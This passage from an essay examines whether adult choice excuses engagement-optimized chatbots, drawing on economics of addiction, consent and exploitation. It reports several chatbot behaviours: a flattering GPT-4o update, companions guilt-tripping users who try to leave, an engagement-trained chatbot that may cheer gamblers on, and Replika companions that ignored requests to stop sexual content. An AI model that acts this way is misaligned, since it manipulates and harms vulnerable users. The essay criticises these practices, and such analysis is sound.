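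It is hard to tell whether OpenAI kept to Altman's proviso. In August 2025, he told the video journalist Cleo Abram that OpenAI had chosen not to do many things that would get "more time in ChatGPT", and gave a "sex bot avatar" as his example. He announced erotica two months later. His statement and the announcement are compatible, because writing a scene on request goes much less far than building an avatar to hold attention. But according to The Decoder, Altman also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, and Turley set his target for daily users in the same month as the announcement. A company may expect to profit from something people want without optimizing for engagement. OpenAI would have broken the proviso if the target had shaped how the friendly personalities behave, but it hasn't published the test results that could show this.

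A company can also drift toward optimizing for engagement by demanding stronger evidence for changes that reduce use than for changes that increase it. After the study with MIT, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested nudging people in marathon sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Those doubts were reasonable, but that April, good results in an A/B test were enough for OpenAI to release the flattering GPT-4o update despite its own specialists' misgivings. Two decisions don't establish a pattern, but if a company regularly applied this double standard, its product would become steadily harder to stop using.

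Defenders of adult choice can reply that novelists also try to keep readers turning pages, and nobody thinks this wrongs the reader. Someone who wants the most gripping roleplay available may want exactly what Southgate's tests would produce. If they know how the company made it, they are choosing the tuning too. This argument doesn't apply to the gambler, who asked for help to stop.

GPT-4o is a harder case, because the warmth people fought to keep probably came partly from updates OpenAI chose using ratings and return visits. Their attachment isn't worthless just because a company helped produce it. OpenAI could go further and argue that when people return every day, even though they could easily switch to another chatbot, this is more reliable evidence of what they want than any survey.

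## Whether heavy use shows what people want

Economists call this kind of argument revealed preference. They infer what people want from what people choose when other options are available, rather than by asking them. If someone spends three hours a night with a chatbot when they could be reading, sleeping or using a rival product, they presumably prefer the chatbot. The defence that adults can choose for themselves depends on this inference. Adults may know best what is good for them, but that supports a company's defence only if their use of its product reflects what they know.

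Many AI developers make the same inference. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), researchers who train systems to learn people's preferences from their behavior often take it for granted.

### Reasons to trust behavior

People are often bad at describing what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. One copy of Claude was given a person's past choices and another only the instructions. On 13 new pairs, the first copy predicted 74% of the person's own choices and the second 71%. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions.

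This counts in favor of revealed preference, but Ellis and Huang measured success by what people chose next, so they showed only that past behavior predicts later behavior. The gambler's betting history would probably predict tonight's bet better than last week's promise to stop would, but that doesn't tell us whether the gambler endorses the betting or the promise.

Economists can also ask how much people would have to be paid to give up a product. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked 1,908 American users whether they would go without all AI chatbots for a month for a randomly drawn sum between $1 and $500 (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). Users would have needed about $124.50 on average, which comes to $172 billion a year across the country. The median was only about $11, so a minority of users account for most of the value. Frequency of use was the best predictor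 of how much a person would need.

That result fits the view that heavy users get more out of chatbots, but people who couldn't stop using them would also ask for a lot of money to give them up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their total does not account for "digital addiction". The offers were also hypothetical.

### Rational addiction

Addiction looks like an obvious exception to revealed preference. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that it need not be. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, describe a person who follows a consistent plan to get the most out of life as a whole, and who knows that using something today will make them want it more tomorrow. A simple version of the idea keeps track of a habit H, which grows with today's use c and otherwise fades at a rate d:

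H tomorrow = (1 − d) × H today + c

A product is addictive if a stronger habit makes the next hour of use more valuable, and harmful if a stronger habit also makes life worse overall. Rational addicts consider both effects before each cigarette or late-night chat, and go ahead only if the pleasure is worth strengthening the habit.

The theory explains some behavior that looks irrational. When past use strongly increases the desire for more, a person can have a tipping point: use just above it grows into a heavy habit, and use just below it dwindles to nothing. Becker and Murphy conclude that people end strong addictions by going "cold turkey", that addicts often binge, and that anxiety can start an addiction. They also expect addicts to respond more to a permanent price rise than to a temporary one. On this account, someone who starts talking to a companion every night after a breakup, and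 still does so a year later, may have decided that the comfort is worth the habit.

If that is right, the government has no reason to protect addicts from themselves and should consider only the costs they impose on others. The economist Jonathan Gruber explains that for smoking, those costs are fairly small because smokers who die early collect less in retirement benefits. A chatbot company could similarly argue that its heaviest users have already weighed the lost sleep against what they get from the chatbot.

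### One more hour at 11 p.m.

Present bias undermines the assumption that people follow a consistent plan. Suppose one more hour of chat gives a user 4 units of benefit while it lasts and causes 6 units of harm the next day, when they are tired at work. The user gives full weight to the present and half weight to everything later.

At 11 p.m.: 4 − ½ × 6 = 1, so they continue.

At noon the same day: ½ × (4 − 6) = −1, so they plan to stop.

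The user learned nothing new between noon and 11 p.m. By then the hour had arrived, so the user gave its pleasure full weight but still gave its later downsides only half.

Impatience alone doesn't cause this reversal. A second user might halve the value of things for every half day they have to wait. At 11 p.m. this user also gets 4 − ½ × 6 = 1 and continues. At noon, the chat is half a day away and the harm about a full day away, so the sum is ½ × 4 − ¼ × 6 = ½, and they already plan to stay up. Becker and Murphy describe this kind of person, who may have harmful habits but sticks to their own plans.

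Both users chatted for an hour at 11 p.m., so their usage data would look the same. But if, at noon, someone offered them a lock that would close the app at 11, the first user would pay up to 1 for it and the second would pay nothing. Willingness to pay for such a lock is therefore good evidence of present bias.

Economists have tested these ideas most thoroughly on smokers. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Gruber and Köszegi (2001) found that people smoked less after their state announced a tax increase but before it took effect. This supports Becker and Murphy's claim that addicts look ahead. But people with present bias can look ahead too, and Gruber and Köszegi cite strong evidence that smokers underestimate how hard it is to quit and look for ways to control themselves. They therefore kept the rational addiction model but gave smokers preferences that are inconsistent over time.

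That change overturns the advice to leave addicts alone. The government now has to consider what Gruber and Köszegi call "internalities", the harm smokers do to their later selves, and this raises the best cigarette tax by at least a dollar a pack. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Optimal Taxes for Sin Goods* cites survey evidence from Canada that higher local cigarette taxes made people happier, which would be surprising if smokers had already been following their best plan.

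Because of present bias, a company can't infer from an extra hour of use at 11 p.m. that the user wanted it, all things considered. That doesn't entitle anyone to overrule the user, because present bias doesn't affect Feinberg's claim that people have a right to govern themselves, wisely or not.

### Two selves in one user

A company can make this mistake even if it only wants to make users happy. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host whose guest has absent-mindedly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host brings more, concluding that the guest loves chips, but the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away.

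In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one user. After each item, such as a post or a chatbot's reply, the impulsive self carries on automatically with probability p. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective self is still interested, and once it loses interest, it gains nothing more from the session. Until then, each item is worth v on average. Every item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. The averages work out as

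Welfare = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the reflective self wants, and the second covers the time after that self would rather have left. The table shows invented cases with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Version of the chatbot | q | p | Replies per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
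| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Somewhat harder to stop | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |

Sessions roughly double in both the second and the fourth version, but welfare doubles in one and almost disappears in the other. Higher engagement is good for the user when it comes from q and bad when it comes only from p, and an A/B test that measures only session length doesn't show which of them caused the increase. If p rises above about 0.91, the reflective self stops opening the app, so a person who deletes a chatbot may have been one of its heaviest users the week before.

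Many real changes affect more than one of these numbers. Humor, for example, might make replies both more enjoyable and harder to leave. If v = 2 + 0.4p and q stays at 0.9, welfare rises from 10 to a peak of 11 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.93, where sessions are longest. A company that made its chatbot somewhat funnier would help users, but if it kept going until sessions stopped growing, users would no longer benefit from the chatbot at all.

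Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self knows roughly how weak the user's self-control is, so it never opens an app that will leave the user worse off on average. Real people can misjudge their self-control. With the original values of v, W and q, someone who thinks p is 0.5 would expect a welfare of 9, but would get −9 if p were actually 0.95.

Users might try to teach a chatbot what they want by leaving when it gives the wrong kind of reply. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies how hard this is when the system adapts to maximize engagement. In the paper's model, a user's reflective self decides whether to start a conversation, and the impulsive self determines how long it lasts. For example, a therapy chatbot can keep people talking longer by validating them, even if this delays their progress.

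Suppose that validating conversations last 30 minutes and frank ones 10. The system will switch to frank ones only if the user refuses more than two-thirds of the validating ones, because accepting a third of them still gives it an average of 10 minutes. With each refusal, the user also loses whatever help that conversation would have given. Shirali proves that only users who plan far enough ahead will find refusing worthwhile, while the system will in effect train everyone else. Even a small extra signal, such as a button for rejecting a kind of reply, makes it much easier for users to change what the system offers.

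### The "Digital Addiction" experiment

These models show what could happen, but not how much of their actual use people would rather avoid. The best measurement comes from social media. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook ads. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

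To test for habit formation, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the comparison group. Three weeks of lighter use had made the apps slightly easier to resist, as we would expect if using them is habit-forming.

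To test for self-control problems, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app. New limits took effect only the next day, so people had to restrict their use in advance. Setting limits was optional and earned no reward, but 89% did so, and use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

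The researchers then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. Revealed preference thus overstates how much people want to use social media, but most of the use would remain. The effect varied widely. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, according to *Digital addiction*, a review of the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026).

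People who overuse a product can still be better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. Estimates of what Americans gain from a single large platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. When participants cut back, they reported fewer signs of addiction, but their well-being improved only a little, and most of that improvement came from better concentration.

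The 31% estimate depends on who was studied, when, and how. The volunteers were not representative of the country, though the estimate rises when the researchers adjust for this. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic and before short videos became dominant on social media. The researchers guided participants through choosing limits that matched their own goals, which probably led more of them to set limits. *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing* (Acland and Chow, 2025) found that only about 25% of players of an online game used voluntary limits when offered them.

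### Products people use but wish did not exist

People with perfect self-control can also use something they would rather live without. A student may open Instagram every day because everyone else at college makes plans there. Their preference doesn't change during the day, but they would be happier if nobody used Instagram.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with college students and real incentives. The usual method asks how much money people would need to quit a platform while everyone else stays on it. By that measure, TikTok and Instagram make students better off. But part of the payment would compensate students for being left out, a harm the platform itself causes. Once the researchers accounted for this harm to non-users, the effect on welfare became negative. Many active users preferred a world without the platform.

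Suppose a student would want $50 to quit Instagram alone but would pay $10 for everyone to quit together. The $50 measures how much the student needs Instagram given that others use it, not whether Instagram has improved the student's life. The $172 billion estimate for chatbots also comes from asking people to quit alone, so it could have the same flaw.

How far this applies to chatbots depends on what people use them for. People mostly use companion products in private, so those without one don't miss out socially. It applies more to schoolwork. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child. Their offers rose by more than 60% as the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. Yet 44% said they would prefer that no students be allowed to use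 AI.

The researchers told some parents about a study in which students who had used AI without restrictions did worse on a later test without it. Of these parents, 57% preferred a world without student AI, but the group was willing to pay just as much for the subscription as the other parents. They seem to have feared that their child would fall behind. This is the chatbot result closest to the social media study, but it concerns parents choosing for teenagers, and competition rather than compulsion.

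National surveys also show that AI use is growing while many people are uneasy about it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. In the same survey, 40% said AI will be worse for society, according to The Next Web (2026). The two groups may largely be different people, and someone can dislike what AI does to society while enjoying their own chatbot, so these figures are much weaker evidence of a trap.

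### What researchers have measured on chatbots

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have estimated how much chatbot use comes from self-control problems. The 31% estimate for social media can't be assumed to hold for chatbots, because the two are used differently. Chatbot users usually have to type something to get the next reply, which gives them more chances to stop than a feed that scrolls automatically. But a chatbot can also ask users why they are leaving, which may make stopping harder. People also use chatbots for work, where they may have planned to spend the extra hour.

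Existing studies provide only indirect evidence about whether people want to use AI as heavily as they do. Zhao and colleagues ran a trial that paid ChatGPT users to stop, much as the social media experiment paid its participants, but the results concern loneliness and time with other people. Shen and colleagues collected accounts of failed attempts to cut back, but only from people who already called themselves addicted. Questionnaires may not provide a clear answer either. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that current measures of AI dependence did not match participants' own reports of whether they felt dependent.

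A large French experiment shows that pleasant conversations can be harmful. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked a randomly chosen group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a comparison group carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier and less satisfied with life. Yet they rated the conversations as enjoyable, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), which gives the study's size as 12,365 participants. A company that relied on ratings would have missed the harm. But the researchers asked people to have these conversations, so the result doesn't show that people who choose them are misjudging what they want.

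There is also new theory. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, model a junior researcher who can do a slow project that builds skill or let an AI produce something quickly. Resisting temptation takes effort, and its cost is

α × (τ − r)²

where τ is the best immediate payoff on offer, r is the immediate payoff of what the person actually does, and α measures how hard they find self-control. Suppose α = 1 and the slow project pays nothing today. If the arrival of AI raises the best immediate payoff from 0.4 to 0.8, the cost of sticking with the project rises from 0.16 to 0.64. The researcher may be worse off without ever using the AI, and usage data would show nothing at all. The same model also has cases in which AI leads people to build more skill, so it doesn't predict harm in general.

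Chatbot companies could run the missing experiment themselves by letting a random group of users set limits for the following day, then measuring how many did so and how much less they used the product.

### Which self has authority

Even a good estimate of self-control problems would depend on a judgment about whose preferences count. In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's "actual" ones, but a defender of adult choice can reject that assumption.

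A user making plans at noon may misjudge the evening. In a busy office, they might forget how lonely the flat feels at 11 p.m. If the hour of chat is really worth 7 tonight, it is worth having even with tomorrow's loss of 6 counted in full, and the noon plan was a mistake. Plans can also be too strict or reflect somebody else's idea of a respectable life, so Frankfurt's distinction doesn't settle the matter.

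A person planning at noon gives the evening's pleasure and the next day's tiredness equal weight, but at 11 p.m. the same person gives the tiredness half as much weight because it comes later. So there is reason to trust the person's judgment at noon about how to balance the two, and their judgment at 11 p.m. about how good the conversation feels. Regret the next morning is a poor guide because the pleasure is over by then and only the tiredness remains, so people may regret even an evening that was worth it.

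A second objection is that people who say they want to cut back may be giving the respectable answer. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and socially desirable responses. This is a good reason to be wary of surveys in which people complain about their phones. The objection is weaker against the social media experiment, where people set limits that actually blocked their apps and were willing to pay to keep them. Anyone who trusts revealed preference has to count those choices too. Still, $4.20 for three weeks is only 20 cents a day, and some participants may have set limits because the researchers seemed to expect it.

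The most serious worry is who would decide what users really want. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes what users say they want and what their behavior suggests from their "deep" preferences, which concern what they ought to choose. To follow the deep preferences when they differ from the other two, developers would have to build in standards that the AI did not learn from the user. A chatbot could then paternalistically refuse almost any request while claiming to obey the user's deep preferences, and the user would have no way to prove it wrong. A company might also claim that its customers' deep preferences are for whatever makes it the most money.

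*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that general assistants should aim at an ideal of what a good assistant does, rather than at one person's preferences, which can change or conflict. This avoids having to decide which preferences reflect a person's true self, but someone still has to decide what a good assistant should do when a person is still using it at 2 a.m.

A chatbot has less need to guess what a user wants when the user has already said so, as the gambler did by asking for help to stop. The gambler may have changed their mind since, but the chatbot can ask. A company that has stored the request can't treat a later session as proof that the gambler wants to keep betting, because the request is evidence that they don't. If a user has never said they want to cut back, the company has much weaker grounds for treating long sessions as a failure of self-control, and many such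 users are probably doing what they want.

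## Whether a user's consent excuses exploitative design

A user who is doing exactly what they want may still have a complaint against the company that profits from it. If a stranger waits until an adult is drunk to ask for their savings, the adult's freedom to give the money away doesn't excuse the stranger, even if nobody else has the right to stop them from giving it. Anti-paternalism limits what people may do to protect others from themselves, so it doesn't excuse the stranger, who isn't trying to protect anyone.

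The defence from adult choice depends on the bolder claim that a company does no wrong by giving adults what they choose. Someone could accept every limit Mill placed on the state and still reject this claim, and Mill himself was unsure about a version of it.

### Mill on the gambling-house keeper

In chapter V of *On Liberty*, Mill asks whether people should be free to encourage whatever others are free to do. He grants that advice affects someone else, so giving it isn't strictly the adviser's own business. But he concludes that advising a permitted act must also be permitted, because people who may decide for themselves must be free to consult each other. He has doubts only when the adviser profits from the advice. For example, he accepts that society must tolerate gambling but asks whether someone should be free to keep a gambling-house.

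In favor of toleration, Mill suggests that earning a living from an act can't make it a crime if it is otherwise allowed. If society has no business deciding that gambling is wrong for the gambler, it may only try to dissuade people from gambling, and others should be just as free to encourage them.

On the other side, the state may at least treat it as an open question whether gambling is bad, and can then fairly exclude advisers who "cannot possibly be impartial" because they profit from one of the answers. People lose nothing if they choose, wisely or foolishly, "on their own prompting". They could still gamble at home or in private clubs they paid for themselves. Mill concedes that a ban on public gambling-houses would never fully work, but argues that it would force them to operate so discreetly that only people who looked for them would know about them.

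Mill finds "considerable force" in the case for banning gambling houses, but declines to decide whether it justifies the "moral anomaly" of punishing the keeper while the gambler goes free.

Mill is more definite about ordinary trade. Sellers of almost anything can gain when customers use too much of it, but he doesn't think this justifies banning alcohol, because people who drink sensibly need somewhere to buy it. He does call the dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness "a real evil", and thinks it justifies restrictions that would otherwise infringe liberty. He would let the state license only respectable sellers and close disorderly pubs, but not reduce the number of pubs just to remove temptation, because that would treat working people as children.

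Most chatbot companies are more like the wine merchant than the gambling-house keeper, since much of what they sell is useful. But an engagement-optimized chatbot can give advice that looks impartial even though its maker has an interest in the answer. People who entered a Victorian gambling-house knew that the keeper wanted them to bet, whereas the gambler who asks a chatbot for a plan at 2 a.m. may think they are getting independent advice.

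### When consent is defective

A company can appeal to a person's choice only if the person was able to make one. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that Feinberg protects self-harming choices from the criminal law only if they are sufficiently voluntary. Mill similarly thinks that people who know about a danger should be free to risk it, unless they are children, delirious, or in "some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents them from thinking properly. A gambler chasing losses in the middle of the night may well be in such a state.

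Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, apply a test of valid consent from medical ethics to AI assistants. The person must have the capacity to consent, know the relevant facts, and decide voluntarily, meaning without control by others. A craving isn't control by someone else, so on this test compulsion matters mainly because it may reduce a person's capacity. The gambler may also lack relevant facts. They probably know that chatbots make mistakes, but not that this one may have learned to cheer gamblers on because other people in their position rewarded it for doing so.

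Accepting the terms of service isn't enough to excuse exploitative design. Manzini and colleagues point out that users often don't read the terms and can't foresee everything they will use a general assistant for. Someone might sign up to practice Spanish and end up confiding in it about a divorce. If they become emotionally dependent on it, they also become less able to decide freely whether to keep using it.

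A product may also change after a user consents to it. In *Ethics of the Attention Economy* (2021), the business ethicists Bhargava and Velasquez imagine a café that secretly makes a customer's coffee more addictive with each purchase. They write that telling the customer might make this less bad, and they think technology companies owe their users at least that disclosure.

The obvious reply is that almost every choice is flawed in some way. People get married while infatuated and order a third drink because they are sad, and if such flaws invalidated consent, hardly anyone could consent to anything. Another reply, which Cosmos Institute's *What You Want To Want* calls the "skill issue" objection, is that users can uninstall apps, mute notifications and set firm limits, and that this self-control gets easier with practice. The essay acknowledges that it is harder for some people than for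 others.

The defense that users consented works for most of them. A lonely person who talks to a companion every evening, understands what it is and has no wish to stop has consented about as well as people consent to most things. The defense fails when someone is in crisis, keeps trying to stop and can't, or believes something false that the company could easily correct. It is also a poor excuse for a company that undermines users' limits, for instance by having a companion send a reproachful message to someone trying to take a week off.

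But companies could supply the missing information. Southgate, the imaginary company that tested twenty friendly styles and kept the one that brought the most people back, could explain this on its sign-up page. Anyone who read the explanation and still signed up would have given informed consent. If Southgate could still wrong them, it must be because people can be exploited even when their consent is valid.

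### Exploitation with consent

Suppose a car breaks down on an empty road in a snowstorm. The driver of the only tow truck nearby usually charges £100 but asks for £1,000. The motorist understands the offer, accepts it, and is better off than if the truck had never come, but the truck driver has still taken unfair advantage of them.

The best-known philosophical work on such cases is Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996). Wertheimer judges whether a price is fair by comparing it with the price in a competitive market, where nobody can take advantage of the motorist being stranded. Feinberg also accepts, in *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), that it can be wrong to profit from people who consented. But he thinks that people who freely consented have no grievance, so the criminal law should not normally prohibit it.

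A companion app can profit from need in a similar way. Muldoon and Parke describe "emotional upselling", in which an app deepens a user's attachment to sell them more. Some users received audio messages from their companions that they had to pay to hear, with a note that sending a first voice message felt "a bit intimate".

Suppose a goodnight message is worth £1 to a user in a normal week and £10 in the week after a breakup, and the app usually sells it for 50p. If the app detects the breakup and charges £9, the user still gains £1, twice their usual gain. But at the usual price they would gain £9.50. The company takes an extra £8.50 because the user is hurting. As in the snowstorm, both sides benefit and the user consents, but the terms are unfair.

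Defenders of such products can reply that many honest people earn a living from others' needs, and that banning a one-sided deal may leave the weaker party with nothing. For example, a motorist stranded in the snow would rather pay £1,000 for help than spend the night there. Wertheimer takes this reply seriously and doesn't assume that the state should forbid a deal just because it is exploitative.

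Users' consent is a problem for Muldoon and Parke's broader argument that companies can profit from prolonging the loneliness they claim to relieve. Muldoon and Parke use the term "cruel companionship" for attachments that promise intimacy but can't become reciprocal. They note that Replika's maker has aimed its marketing at lonely men and people with childhood trauma. But they accept that these dynamics don't affect every user, and experiments have found that companions can relieve loneliness, at least for a week. Some users may know that the relationship isn't reciprocal and want it anyway.

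Selling companionship to lonely people is not exploitative in itself, but it becomes so if the company worsens the terms as a person's need grows, or makes them lonelier in order to sell them more comfort. Similarly, an undertaker who charges every family the same price profits from grief without exploiting anyone, but he would exploit a widow if he added £500 when she started crying.

Some users haven't consented at all. Muldoon and Parke cite a study of Google Play reviews that found roughly 800 reports of Replika companions introducing unwanted sexual content and ignoring requests to stop. Some of these users had said they wanted only friendship. The reviews don't show how common this was, but a company can't defend such behavior as an adult's choice if the user refused it.

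### Whether addicting users is worse than paternalism

Bhargava and Velasquez think addicting people is easier to condemn than the tow truck's price, because the addicted person ends up worse off. Their three arguments are all about social media.

The first concerns harm. They link internet addiction to problems such as poor sleep, depression and isolation, and argue that these damage seven of the ten capabilities that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum considers necessary for a life with dignity. They accept that social media also has great benefits. But companies could provide these without using unpredictable rewards or removing stopping points, so the benefits don't justify the harm.

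Their second argument answers people who object to paternalism because it is insulting. Paternalism may be condescending, since it implies that adults don't know what is good for them, but it does take their good into account. Bhargava and Velasquez argue that a company that addicts its users does something worse by implying that their interests don't matter at all.

They add that social media companies use people's own behavior against them. Unlike a cigarette, a feed can learn what keeps each user scrolling. A chatbot that remembers its users could use what they confide in it to keep them talking.

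The third argument is that addicting users exploits them. Bhargava and Velasquez follow the philosopher Allen Wood, who holds that exploiting people means using them for one's own ends by playing on a weakness. This isn't always wrong, since a basketball player may exploit a defender's lapse of attention. It is wrong when it also disrespects the person, and Bhargava and Velasquez think addicting users disrespects them.

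The weakness in this case is partly the craving and partly the difficulty of avoiding the internet. Someone recovering from a gambling habit can stay away from casinos, but someone recovering from a social media habit may still need to be online for work. Some chatbot users have the same problem. A gambler who needs an assistant for work has to return each morning to the app that encouraged them to bet the night before.

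The argument about harm is the easiest to challenge. Bhargava and Velasquez acknowledge that many of the studies they cite show only correlations, though they also cite experiments in which people felt better after giving up Facebook. Some researchers doubt that social media is addictive at all. The evidence on chatbots is even less clear. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month of regular conversations barely changed most people's emotional health. The argument therefore applies best to the minority who use chatbots compulsively, and doesn't show that a typical user is a victim.

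Defenders of free online services also argue that people value them at far more than the companies earn from each user, which suggests the services aren't exploitative. But an average can't show whether a product exploits some of its users. If 99 people enjoy a product and one can't stop using it, their enjoyment doesn't make up for that person's compulsion.

The charge of disrespect depends on how the company makes its decisions. Using data to give someone better answers doesn't demean them. A company shows concern for its users if it asks whether they are glad they spent time on its product and removes features they regret using, even if some people still find the product hard to put down.

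The business model also matters, because platforms funded by advertising need people's time. Bhargava and Velasquez observe that a cigarette company, by contrast, doesn't care whether its customers smoke the cigarettes or throw them away, as long as they keep buying them. A streaming service can likewise profit from subscribers who rarely watch anything.

Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate from Ark Invest, an investment firm, that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use and could earn five times as much with advertising. At those rates, someone who chats for three hours every night brings in about $33 a year, or $164 with ads. If the user would rather have spent those 1,095 hours on something else, they lose far more than the company gains.

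### How manipulation weakens the defence

The defence that users are adults making their own choices relies on the principle that people's decisions deserve respect because they reflect their own judgment. A company that gets a decision by bypassing that judgment can't use this defence.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation, and Graff (2025) compares several accounts in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". Robert Noggle says manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of standards the manipulators themselves accept, such as the standard that emotions should fit the situation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether an influence sufficiently engages people's capacity to reflect and deliberate.

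These definitions can give different answers about how companions respond to goodbyes. A companion that claims it would be hurt if the user left encourages guilt that probably doesn't fit the situation. That would be manipulation on Noggle's account if someone intended it. But the user can see the plea, so it isn't obviously covert. Sunstein's definition fits both this plea and the "one more thing" reply better, since guilt and curiosity can keep people in a conversation without giving them a good reason to stay.

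One objection is that people often enjoy being manipulated. They pay to see horror films and magic shows, and some users want a jealous companion. If an adult asks a chatbot to play a possessive boyfriend, the character's pleading may be part of what they wanted.

The user's consent is a good defence of the story, but not of everything that happens around it. Theatergoers who agree to let the actors frighten them have not agreed to let them block the exit. When a user says goodnight because they have work in the morning, they are talking about their real life, and the chatbot should let them go. If it is unclear whether a goodbye is part of the story, the chatbot can ask once and accept the answer.

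### When nobody at the company intended it

A company might also object that manipulation requires a manipulator, and that none of its staff planned to influence anyone this way. In Graff's example, Alice sees photos on a social network of her friends at parties and grows dissatisfied with her own evenings at home. She then sees a concert ad and buys two tickets. The network's algorithm had learned that people like Alice are more likely to click on such ads after seeing such photos.

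It is hard to say who intended this effect. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions of its own, and its carefully worded public statements would be poor evidence of them. Perhaps no employee foresaw it. It would be even more controversial to say that the algorithm intended the effect.

Graff discusses a proposal by Pepp and colleagues on which manipulation doesn't require an intention. On their account, something is manipulative only if its tendency to influence people in a certain way partly explains why it happens. If Alice's friend Brandon happens to invite her to a concert while she is feeling low, he isn't manipulating her, because he would have invited her anyway. The ad's timing is different, because the algorithm selected it for its effect on people like her.

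Graff thinks this is a step in the right direction but warns that usually nobody can explain why a neural network produced a particular output. With chatbots, an explanation is sometimes possible. For example, Chai's system chose between drafts by predicting whether users would keep talking, and that prediction was why a user received one draft rather than another.

Graff proposes treating harmful online influence as a kind of negligence. Such influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the company could avoid it. If a housing company neglects a building and it collapses on the tenants, the company is at fault whatever it intended. No one has to prove that a particular user lost control, just as a company that exposes people to asbestos does wrong even if none of them gets cancer.

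Negligence explains why a careless company is at fault, but exploitation seems to involve more than carelessness. If a shop's faulty till overcharges customers who can't read the display, that is at first a mistake. An owner who is told about the fault but leaves it and keeps the money is exploiting those customers, even though nobody designed the till to overcharge them. A company can likewise exploit people through an optimizer that nobody aimed at them, if it learns what the optimizer is doing and continues to profit from it.

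A company that trained a chatbot on users' approval in 2022 might reasonably have been surprised to find it praising relapses. But since Williams and colleagues published their experiments in 2024, any company that trains on such feedback has had good reason to test for this, and failing to do so would be negligent. If the company finds the problem in its own tests and releases the model anyway because more users return, it is knowingly profiting from their weakness, even if it doesn't want anyone to relapse.

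Companies should also expect some users to become dependent. Manzini and colleagues explain that people attribute human qualities to AI assistants largely involuntarily, so emotional dependence can develop even if no developer intended it. They also note that users have little power in the relationship. Anger and loss of trust can hurt a human friend who takes advantage of someone's affection, but an AI assistant has no feelings to hurt.

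Public evidence of what companies knew is rare. Bhargava and Velasquez take no position on whether social media companies meant to addict people, but they quote Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, who admitted that he and other founders knowingly exploited a vulnerability in human psychology. If such an admission is accurate, a company can't claim to have been surprised by what its algorithm did.

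### What tobacco and gambling companies said about choice

Other industries have also defended themselves by appealing to personal responsibility. In a trial that ended in 1988, American cigarette companies argued that Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer, had known the risks and chosen to smoke. The jury found her 80% responsible. It awarded her husband $400,000 on a separate claim about one company's advertising, but an appeals court later overturned the award.

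The tobacco industry's position was inconsistent. In 1994, the heads of seven companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In 2006, a federal judge found that the major companies had known for decades that it was, publicly denied it, and designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to keep people addicted. People can take responsibility for a risk only if they know about it, and these companies had concealed one of the most important facts about smoking.

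Gambling companies raise a different problem, because most players know the casino has an advantage. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years interviewing gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). Many of the heaviest players told her they were no longer playing to win. They wanted to stay in "the zone", a trance-like state in which their worries disappeared. Designers helped them stay there with comfortable seats, fast games and reels programmed to show more near misses than mechanical reels would.

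The gambling industry promoted "responsible gaming", which encouraged players to set limits and seek help if they couldn't keep to them. Schüll argues that this approach treats the problem as a defect in a minority of gamblers and draws attention away from the machines. The advice may still be good for individual players. But a company that tells people to take breaks while designing a machine that makes breaks less likely shouldn't blame them alone when they keep playing.

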